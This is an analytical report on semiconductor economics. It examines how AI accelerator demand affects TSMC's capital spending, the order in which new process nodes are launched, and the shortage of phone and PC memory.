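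By late 2026, AI orders were probably close to covering all of TSMC's capex, and may have more than covered it. They did not cover it in 2025, when capex took about 55% of operating cash and AI brought in at most about 40% of revenue.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. TSMC doesn't publish its profits by product, and AI chips may earn more or less than the average. Some of HPC's growth will have come from ordinary servers. On the other hand, requiring AI chips to fund all the capex is a harsh test, because part of it is for phone-chip capacity that TSMC wouldn't need without phone customers.

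Revenue from smartphone chips is also falling behind the rising cost of factories. TSMC spent $17.2 billion on capex in 2020 and $29.8 billion in 2024. Its 2026 budget is $60–64 billion, while smartphone chips brought in only about $35 billion in 2025. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that A14 will cost even more.

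The two markets gain most from sharing the cost of research. TSMC increased its research spending by 21% in 2025. Its HPC revenue grew by about NT$717 billion that year, nearly three times its total research budget.

For 2026, TSMC planned to spend about 7% of revenue on research, or about $11 billion based on the revenue it expected in January. Most of that was for N2, A16, A14 and their successors. If phone revenue disappeared and research shrank in proportion, TSMC would still have almost $9 billion for research, compared with about $8 billion in 2025, so it would lose roughly one year's growth. In 2017, losing Apple alone would have cut research well below what TSMC was already spending.

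### Nvidia overtakes Apple

TSMC's annual report lists every customer that provides at least 10% of revenue, but not by name. "Customer A" paid NT$727 billion in 2025, or 19% of revenue, up from NT$352 billion and 12% the year before. "Customer B" paid NT$645 billion, slightly more than the year before, but its share of revenue fell from 22% to 17%.

Customer A is almost certainly Nvidia. According to a forum post by user nl (2026), a Taiwan News report identified it from an interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was now TSMC's largest customer. Customer B seems to be Apple, which was long the largest customer. TSMC won't confirm the ranking. "We don't discuss that," Huang of TSMC said when Culpium asked about it for *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*.

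SemiAnalysis estimates that Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, or 20% of TSMC's revenue, which looks too high. If Apple is Customer B, it spent about $20.7 billion at the year's average exchange rate, or 17% of revenue. SemiAnalysis's estimates for earlier years are more accurate. Its peak of 25% for Apple matches the share that TSMC reports for its largest customer in 2023.

In 2025, Customer A accounted for 41% of TSMC's growth and Customer B for 2%. The other 57% came from the remaining 532 customers, so Nvidia was a less dominant source of growth than Apple was in 2017.

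Nvidia pays for only part of the factories, as Apple did. Customer A's payments in 2025 equaled 57% of TSMC's capex, while Apple's in 2017 equaled about 65% of the capex budget.

Analysts expected the gap between Nvidia and Apple to widen in 2026. MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* cites forecasts that Nvidia would spend about $33 billion, or 22% of TSMC's revenue, and Apple $27 billion, or 18%. These forecasts are already out of date. They imply total revenue of $150 billion, but TSMC now expects growth of about 44%, which would bring its revenue to about $176 billion. Either Nvidia and Apple are spending more than the analysts forecast or their shares of revenue are smaller.

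According to the same article, analysts think Nvidia has replaced Apple as the customer whose volume justifies investment in each new node. Nvidia is large enough, but such a customer's orders also have to be predictable, and TSMC has less experience with AI demand than with demand for new iPhones, which Apple launches every autumn.

### How AI money reaches a factory

Cloud companies and AI developers pay Nvidia and other designers for accelerators, and the designers pay TSMC for wafers and packaging. TSMC builds new factories mainly with cash earned from earlier ones. Its customers took an average of 28 days to pay in the third quarter of 2026, so most of the money arrives after TSMC has made the chips, and years after it started building the factory that made them.

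TSMC can afford to wait. At the end of September it held NT$4 trillion (about $126 billion) in cash and securities, roughly two years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. But if it builds a factory and the orders don't come, it still bears the cost.

Customers can take on some of that risk in advance. A non-cancellable order obliges them to pay for wafers even if they no longer want them. A deposit goes further because the foundry already holds the money. TSMC asked for deposits on some large orders in the 1990s. A customer that only provides a demand forecast pays nothing if the forecast is wrong.

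Nvidia's disclosed outstanding commitments to suppliers are weak evidence about who pays for new factories. The total covers memory and other components as well as wafers, and a commitment to buy chips for the next year or so does not pay for a factory that opens in three years. A contract would show that AI companies had underwritten new logic capacity only if it named that capacity and ran for several years after it opened.

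TSMC's statements to investors suggest that it relies heavily on forecasts. It starts planning with customers at least two to three years ahead, and cloud companies now approach it directly to ask for capacity. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth about its needs, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Because every customer plans to win and not all of them can, TSMC makes its own, lower estimate of demand.

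TSMC also checks whether anyone will be able to use the chips. 张 reports that it has sent teams to look at the construction and power supply of American data centres, and Wei said the results were good. A company would have less reason to inspect its customers' building sites if they had signed binding contracts for all its future output.

Some chip designers have also begun to invest in the companies that buy their products. This makes demand harder to judge, because an order partly funded by the supplier is weaker evidence of what the buyer can afford. When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC would do the same, Wei said it had made no such arrangements so far. TSMC still depends on its customers' deals, though, because some of the chips they order may be for buyers they have helped to finance.

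### Which plans are firm?

Large numbers for future factories can mean very different things. The table shows how far TSMC's plans had got by October 2026.

| Plan | Status |
|---|---|
| 2026 capex of $60–64 billion | Annual budget, raised from $52–56 billion in July and kept in October |
| New N3 factory in Tainan | On schedule for volume production in the first half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona factory | Built, with machines going in; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
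| N3 production at the second Japanese factory | In progress, with production due in 2028 |
| Another N3 factory in Tainan | Announced in October, with production due in the first half of 2028 |
| A further $100 billion for Arizona | Announced in July without a firm schedule |
| Factories in Texas | TSMC is assessing the state as a location |
| Use of Elon Musk's Terafab | Under discussion |

TSMC's 2026 budget is the most certain item, because the company is already spending the money. It allocates 70–80%, or $42–51 billion, to advanced processes, about 10% to specialty technologies, and the remaining 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

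The Arizona total is much less certain. The extra $100 billion brings TSMC's announced investment there to $265 billion, or more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate. Wei said the spending schedule would depend on the market and on customers' demand. TSMC has not published a budget for 2027 either. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, but the company has said only that its capex for 2026–2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

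Even so, TSMC's decisions are good evidence that it no longer needs growth in phones and PCs to justify new factories. In October it told investors that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were still hurting consumer markets, and that it was planning cautiously for 2027. In the same call it confirmed the largest capital spending budget in its history and announced another factory. It had nearly 20 under construction. It attributed the spending to strong customer demand over several years, including demand from AI agents.

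TSMC's new N3 factories are especially hard to explain by demand for phones, though the company has not said which customers they are for. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target, and N3 has been in volume production since late 2022. Leading phone chips are starting to move to N2, while accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin are only now moving to N3.

The case for decoupling is weaker for the newest nodes. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027, citing demand from smartphones as well as HPC and AI. It also reports strong interest in A14 from both smartphone and HPC/AI customers. AI demand alone may be able to pay for these nodes, but TSMC is not planning them on that basis.

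### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

AI companies could also pay for advanced factories by taking their orders to Samsung or Intel. An analyst raised this with Wei in July, saying several American companies were already talking to both. Such talks matter less than an order with a volume and a date, because even designers that intend to stay with TSMC benefit from having a credible alternative when they negotiate.

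AI demand can also help Samsung fund logic factories through its memory business. The memory shortage has made that business very profitable, and Samsung can spend some of the profit on its foundry, even if few accelerator designers use it yet. Intel has the support of the US government. Both companies can therefore build some capacity before customers have paid for it, much as TSMC did at the start with Taiwanese state money.

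Wei answered that money isn't enough. He said a chip designer that chooses a new foundry has to learn its process, make test chips, adapt its product and wait for the factory to increase production, which takes about five years in all. He has an interest in saying so, but his estimate is consistent with TSMC's schedule for A14. If he is right, an AI company that switched in 2026 would not get large volumes from its new supplier until about 2031.

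Packaging may be easier to move to another supplier. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's rival method. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, so it gains if Intel packages chips that TSMC lacks the capacity to package. Intel could then earn money from AI without making advanced AI processors itself.

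The shortage has strengthened TSMC's position in the meantime. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, up from 59.5% a year earlier. On revenue of $46.7 billion, the difference is worth about $3.2 billion a quarter, or nearly 25% of capex. Fuller factories and lower costs explain part of the rise. Wei says he won't raise prices four- or fivefold, as he suggested memory makers had, because his customers could not survive it.

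Elon Musk's companies need AI chips, and under his Terafab project they would pay for a chip factory and its machines themselves instead of buying wafers and leaving the foundry to invest. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He said several kinds of partnership were possible but that TSMC would have to run the factory.

Such a deal would move much of the financial risk from TSMC to the customer, who would be left with an expensive factory if demand fell. It would also give Musk's companies access to a process that would otherwise take them years to develop. Wei described only TSMC's side of the talks and mentioned no agreement on money, ownership or dates.

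## Do AI chips still need phone chips to go first on each new process?

AI companies may now be able to pay for TSMC's new factories, but TSMC also has to get each new process working, which it has usually done by making phone chips.

In yield learning, engineers trace faulty dies to causes such as stray particles or misaligned layers. This takes many wafers, because a fault that ruins one die in a thousand is hard to spot in a small batch.

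### How much does practice lower costs?

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the effect for DRAM, using quarterly shipments from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. They note that up to 90% of a new chip's early output could be faulty, falling to less than 10% as the maker gained experience. They had no production cost data, so they estimated costs from prices and market shares. On average, a company's cost fell by 20% each time its experience doubled. The estimates for individual DRAM products ranged from 10% to 27%.

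At 20% per doubling, five doublings cut the cost to about a third. Going from 1,000 wafers to 2,000 saves the same percentage as going from 100,000 to 200,000, so cost falls most per wafer during the earliest orders. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, also finds that learning effects are larger at the start of a product's life.

Irwin and Klenow found little evidence that experience with one generation of DRAM made the next one cheaper. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. If the same were true of processors, making phone chips on N3 would do little to prepare TSMC for N2, and the first customer on each node would benefit little from TSMC's experience with earlier nodes.

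More recent evidence from foundries suggests otherwise. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. Their main estimate is that costs fall by 22% with each doubling of experience, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 28%. But the result depends heavily on what counts as experience:

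| What counts as experience | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|
| The foundry's own wafers on the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its wafers on other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' wafers on the same technology | 22.3% |

In the main estimate, a wafer that a foundry made on a different technology adds 18% as much experience as one it made on the same technology. TSMC would therefore bring some useful experience even to a node that phone makers never used, though it would learn far more from making wafers on that node.

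The foundry study is closer to TSMC's situation than the DRAM study is, but its data stop before N5, it infers costs from prices, and it identifies only the country where each wafer was made, not the company.

Goldberg and colleagues also estimate that Taiwan's foundries, mostly TSMC, priced low to gain experience, which reduced their margins by 8.6 percentage points in the median case. So TSMC itself seems to have paid for some of the learning on new processes in the past.

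### Why small dies can go first

With *D* randomly placed defects per square centimetre, the yield of a die of *A* square centimetres is e^(−*A* × *D*). For a phone die of 1 cm² and an accelerator die of 8 cm², that gives:

| Defects per cm² | Phone die | Accelerator die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Halving the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a phone maker about 10% more working dies, but it more than doubles the number an accelerator designer gets. A phone maker can therefore sell chips from a process that is still nearly useless for very large dies. Engineers would probably learn about as much from accelerator wafers, since most defects come from the process rather than the size of the die, but the customer would have far fewer chips to sell.

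Kundojjala and colleagues put TSMC's yield on N3 at more than 80% for a die of 1.5 cm². By the formula, a process that yields exactly 80% at that size would yield only 30% at 8 cm². Real accelerators have higher yields, partly because designers don't need every part of the die to work.

An accelerator has many identical cores, so the designer can switch off a few faulty ones and still sell the chip. Suppose the cores cover 6 cm² of an 8 cm² die and the designer accepts up to two faulty ones. At 0.2 defects per cm², the chance of at most two defects among the cores is 88%. The other 2 cm² must have no defects, and the chance of that is 67%. Multiplying the two gives a yield of 59%, compared with 20% if the whole die had to be free of defects.

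Designers can also split an accelerator into several small dies, or chiplets, and join them in the package. Splitting helps only if the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them. Eight untested dies with a yield of 82% each would all work only 20% of the time, the same yield as one large die. With testing, the manufacturer throws away only the bad dies.

A wafer has room for roughly 65 dies of 8 cm² or 640 of 1 cm². The number of working accelerators per wafer is then:

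| Design | At 0.2 defects per cm² | At 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| One large die, no faults allowed | 13 | 29 |
| One large die, up to two faulty cores | 38 | 52 |
| Eight small dies, tested before joining | 65 | 72 |

The last row is somewhat too favourable, because chiplets need extra area for the connections between them and some will fail during packaging. Still, on a process with many defects, an accelerator made from small dies loses only slightly more than a phone chip does.

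### Who went first on N5, N3 and N2?

| Node | First major phone chips | First major accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 (Apple and Huawei) | 2022 (Nvidia's H100) |
| N3 | 2023 (Apple) | 2025 (AMD's MI350X and Google's TPU v7) |
| N2 | September 2026 (Apple's A20 Pro) | Third quarter of 2026 (AMD's MI455X) |

On N5 and N3, AI accelerators came about two years after phone chips. Nvidia then stayed on versions of N5 for another generation. Its Blackwell chips, which include the B300, use a custom version called 4NP, and Nvidia moves to N3 only with their successor, Rubin.

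*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that N3B, the first version of TSMC's N3 process, had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. Most of the demand came from phones and PCs. TSMC then introduced N3E, a simpler and cheaper version with far fewer EUV layers. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, and Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 use N3P, another refined version. All three companies avoided N3B by waiting.

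Phone makers are now leaving N3 to go first on N2, the newest node, partly because of AI demand. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips to take most of N3's output in 2026, and they think the N3 shortage is speeding up the phone makers' move. Companies that can't get enough N3 wafers can keep selling older products or go straight to N2.

AMD did not wait for phone chips to go first on TSMC's N2 process. In April 2025, AMD (2025) announced that its Venice server processor was the first high-performance computing product taped out on N2, meaning that its finished design had gone to the factory. AMD had also got the first samples running. TSMC began volume production on N2 late that year and planned to ramp up five N2 factories in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice*. In May 2026, 13 months after the tape-out announcement, AMD (2026) said it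 had begun to increase production of Venice.

AMD's new accelerator, the MI455X, also uses N2, but only for its compute dies. Chiam and colleagues report that the other logic dies in the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X, stay on N3. AMD therefore limited its exposure to the new process by using it only where it would help most. AMD sells the MI455X in a rack called Helios, which holds 72 accelerators and 18 Venice processors, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026).

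In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Patel warned that AMD's plan to use a brand-new process could delay its chips. He saw the plan as a bet on scaling up faster than Nvidia.

So far the bet seems to have worked. *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that Helios would ship by the end of the third quarter. According to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), AMD did start shipping the MI455X in volume that quarter, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have their first racks running. AMD also sold its first Venice processors in the third quarter and expects Helios deliveries to rise substantially in the fourth. But none of these announcements gives the yield or the number of accelerators shipped, so AMD may have kept to its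 schedule by paying for many faulty dies.

Apple introduced its first 2nm phone chip in the same quarter, on 9 September (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Unveils A20 Pro as First 2nm Smartphone Chip*). These dates don't show whose wafers TSMC made first, because an accelerator reaches its buyer about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, and Apple has to build up a stock of phones before a launch. AMD claimed to have the first HPC product on N2, not the first product of any kind.

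AMD's N2 accelerators arrived at about the same time as Apple's phone chips, but phone orders still supplied most of the early volume from which TSMC's engineers could learn. Patel expected Apple to take most of the N2 wafers made in 2026 and AMD only "a little bit".

### Will phones go first again?

TSMC's roadmap seems to point towards a permanent split between phone chips and AI chips. The April 2026 version has separate paths for mobile chips and for AI and HPC chips, according to *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC* (Hutcheson, 2026). Hutcheson calls it the first such split in an industry roadmap since 1992. Cost and power use matter most for phone chips, while AI chips need performance and are limited by heat.

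A16 is a TSMC process mainly for AI chips. (TSMC's A14 and A16 processes are unrelated to the Apple phone chips with the same names.) On most chips, the wires that supply power share the front of the wafer with the wires that carry signals. A16 moves the power wires to the back, which leaves more room for signal wires and helps chips that draw a lot of power. Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip A16, and Patel says its first customer will be an AI company.

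An AI chip will probably be the first made on A16, but that would be weak evidence that AI chips no longer need phone chips to go first. TSMC developed A16 from N2, which it is learning to run with Apple's wafers. The new part of A16 is the power supply on the back of the chip, and AI companies would have to pay for TSMC's learning on that part themselves.

A14 is a better test because it is a full new generation, and TSMC is designing it for phones as well as HPC. HPC customers will also get a separate version that delivers power through the back of the chip. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple would take 48% of N2 and A16 combined, its first share below half of a new node in a decade, and then 67% of A14. If they are right, A16 is a temporary exception, and phones will return to their old position on A14.

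Patel co-wrote that forecast, but in the later interview he said Apple would increasingly be neither the first on a new node nor the buyer of most of its wafers, and would end up "like any old customer". He was talking about the general trend, not A14 in particular, but the two views are hard to reconcile.

Recent news fits the interview better. 张 reports that in October TSMC's C.C. Wei said more customers were helping to develop A14 than had helped with N2 at the same stage, and that he expected A14 to be the larger node. If A14 were only as large as N2 and A16 combined, Apple would need 40% more wafers to raise its share from 48% to 67%, and it would need even more if A14 is larger. Apple could perhaps use that many by putting more of its own designs in Macs and other devices, but TSMC is planning cautiously for consumer markets in 2027, and AMD expects PC shipments to fall by a double-digit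 percentage that year.

The forecast is more plausible for A14's first year than for its full production run. Apple could take two-thirds of the early wafers if AI companies waited, as Nvidia did on N5 and N3, but Apple's share could fall once they began using A14. TSMC plans trial production on A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028, so there will be no firm evidence for some time.

### What would a launch without phones cost?

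A new node could probably launch with AI chips instead of phone chips. AMD has shown that it can ship an accelerator with compute dies made on a process in its first year. Server processors would also suit early wafers because designers can build them from small dies. The cost would depend mostly on whether AI companies replaced the missing phone orders.

Suppose phone chips did not go first on a new process, and that they would have supplied half of the early wafers. TSMC would then have made half as many wafers on that process by any given date. If costs fall by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, each chip would cost 25% more than with the phone orders. If phones would have supplied three-quarters of the wafers, each chip would cost 56% more.

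The delay depends on how quickly production rises. If monthly output climbs steadily from zero, total output grows with the square of time, so with half the wafers TSMC would need about 17 months to gain the experience it would otherwise gain in 12. With a quarter, it would need 24 months. Losing phone chip orders would therefore delay the node by roughly five months to a year. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it ignores what TSMC would learn from its other nodes.

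If AI companies took over all the phone makers' early wafers, there would be little or no delay, but they would get fewer chips for their money. At $20,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate for N3, 100,000 wafers would cost $2 billion (N2 wafers cost more). With 0.2 defects per cm², those wafers would yield 3.8 million working dies, assuming a large die that can have up to two faulty cores. With 0.1 defects per cm², they would yield 5.2 million. The higher defect rate would therefore lose about a quarter of the output, or roughly $500 million worth of wafers. For a die that can't have any faults, the loss would rise to about $1.1 billion.

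The extra defects raise the wafer cost of a working die from about $390 to $520 if a die with some faulty cores is still usable, and from about $690 to $1,520 if it isn't. AI companies could afford either increase, because accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The lost output would matter more than the extra cost, because the companies are short of chips and could have bought wafers on an older node with fewer defects.

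TSMC might also bear some of the cost. Goldberg and colleagues cite a TSMC contract that guaranteed a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. TSMC also accepts lower profits while a new node starts up. It expected N2 to reduce its margin by three to four percentage points, even with Apple as a customer. On the revenue of about $100 billion that it expects in the second half of 2026, that would be $3–4 billion.

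Some of Apple's contribution would be harder to buy. Kundojjala and colleagues say Apple placed hundreds of engineers at TSMC's headquarters, where they helped develop the design kits that describe to chip designers what a new process can do. Apple's yearly phone launches also gave TSMC a fixed deadline. AI companies have the money and engineers to take over this work, but either several competing designers would have to agree on what they wanted from the process, or one of them would have to be large enough to decide.

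AI chip designers have little reason to go first on a new process while phone makers keep buying the early wafers. Going first does give a designer the new process sooner, which is why AMD took the risk. Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer by waiting until others had paid for the wafers with the worst yields.

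## Why has AI demand made phone and PC memory scarce?

Phone makers can still get TSMC's newest wafers early, but AI companies are outbidding them for memory. Phone makers shipped 255 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year before. This was the steepest fall ever recorded for a single quarter, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. IDC blames the fall on the cost of memory, which had risen by about 350% in a year.

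### How HBM displaces ordinary memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can use the same factory space for phone memory or for HBM, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. The ratio is nearly four for HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, and they expect it to rise again with HBM4E in 2027. HBM needs more area because each die in a stack must have room for vertical connections to its neighbours, and one bad die can spoil the whole stack.

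If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the area used for the 288 gigabytes of HBM in a B300 could have made 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM for their CPUs. Nvidia's Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes, which is three times as much as the previous model and enough for 128 of those phones.

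This demand arrived when memory makers were building few new factories. Patel said in his March 2026 interview that they lost money in 2023, when prices were low, and decided not to build. Prices did not recover strongly until 2025, and the companies took another three to six months to start construction. A memory factory takes about two years to build, so he expected little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Micron got some sooner by buying a factory from a Taiwanese company that made older types of chip.

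The industry is still making more memory each year. IDC (2025) expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026 and supply of NAND flash, which stores files and apps, to grow by 17%. Both rates were below the historical norm. Chiam and colleagues say HBM is absorbing most of the DRAM wafer capacity that makers add. HBM sales nearly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron estimates that Epoch AI uses.

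### What has happened to prices?

Average prices rose 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). IDC reported a smaller, low double-digit increase in memory costs for the third quarter, and the research firm TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth.

TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded over the year, its quarterly forecasts would leave DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, so phone makers would not get cheap memory back even though price increases are slowing.

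NAND may become cheaper before DRAM does. TrendForce expects a NAND surplus, with contract prices flat or slightly down in early 2027 and falling from the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Patel said in March that phones and PCs use a larger share of the world's NAND than of its DRAM, so when people buy fewer devices, more NAND becomes available.

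Patel also estimated that the 12 gigabytes of DRAM in an iPhone used to cost up to about $50, at $3–4 per gigabyte, but cost nearly $150 by March, at about $12 per gigabyte. In the same estimate, more expensive storage added about another $50 per phone. Apple can spread the added cost over a phone that sells for $1,000.

A cheap phone uses less memory, but its maker has much less room to absorb the cost. Suppose a $150 phone has 4 gigabytes of DRAM, which cost $14 at $3.50 per gigabyte. After a 350% rise, the same memory costs $63. The maker has to raise the phone's price by about a third, accept a loss, or stop selling it.

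### Cheap phones are disappearing

In December, IDC forecast that phone and PC shipments would fall by more than 10% in both 2026 and 2027. The figures below come from Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive*, 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) and TechSpot. Figures marked "about" are derived from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
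|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million | 982 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 | |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million | about 236 million |

The expected fall in phone shipments is concentrated in cheap phones. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects shipments of more expensive phones to rise slightly, from about 734 million to 773 million. Some of those will be phones that used to cost less than $200, because IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30%.

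The cheapest phones are the worst affected. Makers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, but shipments in that band fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). In *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026), IDC expects this part of the market to remain unprofitable even after the shortage ends. The same forecast has shipments falling 23% in 2026 in the Middle East and Africa, where cheap phones are common, compared with 6.3% in North America.

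Apple has done much better than most Android phone makers, partly because it secured memory early. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. Apple's relative strength helps explain why TSMC's smartphone revenue barely fell in the third quarter of 2026 while phone shipments dropped by 22%. Most of the decline was in cheap phones, which rarely use chips made on TSMC's newest nodes.

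PC makers face a similar problem. In February, Gartner (2026) expected memory to reach 23% of the cost of a PC's parts, up from 16% in 2025. It also expected PCs priced below $500 to disappear by 2028. IDC expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

Memory makers are also dropping some consumer products. They are phasing out GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, even though some PC brands are considering it again to save money, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). The largest companies keep cutting production of the DRAM used in televisions and home networking equipment, which leaves buyers dependent on smaller Taiwanese suppliers. PC memory supply may shrink in 2027 as factories switch to server products.

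*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts. It can hardly refer to total production, since TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027 with only modest further price rises.

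### Did anyone predict the fall in phone sales?

In February 2026, IDC (2026) predicted that phone shipments would fall by 12.9% that year and grow by 1.9% in 2027. A month later, SemiAnalysis's Patel predicted a collapse to 800 million phones in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Putting IDC's forecasts on the same scale, using its figure of 1.27 billion for 2025, gives:

| Forecast | Phones in 2026 | Phones in 2027 |
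|---|---|---|
| IDC, February | about 1.10 billion | about 1.12 billion |
| Patel, March | 800 million | 500–600 million |
| IDC, May | 1.09 billion | about 1.08 billion |
| Popal and colleagues of IDC, August | about 1.06 billion | about 1.03 billion |
| IDC, December | 1.09 billion | 953 million |

IDC's forecast for 2026 has been much more accurate than Patel's so far. The 22% fall in shipments in the third quarter was the largest of the year to date. If 2025 shipments were spread fairly evenly over the year, fourth-quarter shipments would have to fall by about four-fifths from a year earlier for Patel to be right.

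IDC's first forecast for 2027 is also closer than Patel's to IDC's latest figure, but IDC wrongly expected a small recovery and has since cut its forecast by about 170 million phones. Patel correctly expected a second steep fall, though his range is still 350–450 million phones below IDC's latest figure. Actual sales in 2027 could still change this comparison.

SemiAnalysis's written forecast was much less extreme than Patel's. Chiam and colleagues, writing in the same month, assumed consumer device shipments would fall 10–15% in 2026, which is close to what IDC now expects for both phones and PCs. Estimates based on Patel's numbers would have greatly overstated how much memory AI companies would gain from phone makers.

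Patel based his forecast partly on reports that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their production of low-end and mid-range phones. But Apple and Samsung held up better, and many buyers paid the higher prices. Some makers also raised production in late 2026 because they expected parts to be even scarcer the next year, which may have moved some shipments from 2027 into 2026.

### How much memory does AI gain when phone sales fall?

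Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM a 10%, 25% or 50% fall in consumer device shipments would free in 2026. A 25% fall would free 27.7 billion gigabits, or about 7% of that year's total DRAM demand. They note that this equals nearly 80% of HBM demand, which makes phones and PCs look like a large source of memory for AI.

But that compares bits of ordinary DRAM with bits of HBM. If memory makers used the freed wafers for HBM, they would get only a third as many bits, or a quarter as many with HBM4. The last two columns of the table correct for this.

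| Cut in consumer shipments | Share of all DRAM demand | Share of HBM demand, bit for bit | After conversion at 3 to 1 | After conversion at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 7% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 14% | 160% | 53% | 40% |

A 25% cut would therefore supply only about a quarter of the year's HBM. At a ratio of three, that would still be enough for about 4 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, if there were also enough processors and packaging.

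The real gain from falling phone sales is probably smaller. Cheap phones contain less memory than expensive ones, so losing a quarter of all phones frees less than a quarter of phone memory. Chiam and colleagues also think memory makers had already planned for a 10–15% fall in consumer shipments, so AI companies would gain extra memory only if sales fell by more than that.

But memory makers can also use the freed wafers for server DRAM instead of HBM. AI companies then get roughly one bit for each bit that phone makers lose. 蘇 reports that makers were still moving capacity from phone memory to servers in the fourth quarter of 2026.

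The estimates also imply that AI has little consumer memory left to take. If a 50% cut frees 14% of DRAM demand, all consumer devices account for only about 28% of it. Patel said in his interview that their share of memory demand was more than half. He may have been including NAND, but the lower figure fits his colleagues' calculations for DRAM.

### Why phone buyers still affect the price of AI chips

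Memory makers used to earn higher profit margins on HBM than on ordinary DRAM, which gave them an incentive to switch to HBM. The shortage has weakened that incentive. By March 2026, margins on ordinary DRAM had nearly caught up with those on HBM, or passed them, because earlier contracts had fixed HBM prices while ordinary DRAM prices kept rising.

HBM needs three or four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as conventional DRAM, so it has to sell for three or four times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. The table uses Patel's prices for phone DRAM and applies IDC's 350% increase to the original price.

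| Price of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte | HBM price needed at 3 to 1 | HBM price needed at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50, before the shortage | $10.50 | $14 |
| $12, in March 2026 | $36 | $48 |
| About $16, after a 350% rise | $47 | $63 |

TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3–5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24–44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes. Even the top of that range is below both prices in the last row. The comparison is rough because DRAM prices vary by customer, and it leaves out the extra cost of stacking and testing HBM. But it supports Chiam and colleagues' view that AI chip designers will have to pay more to get memory makers to switch more wafers to HBM.

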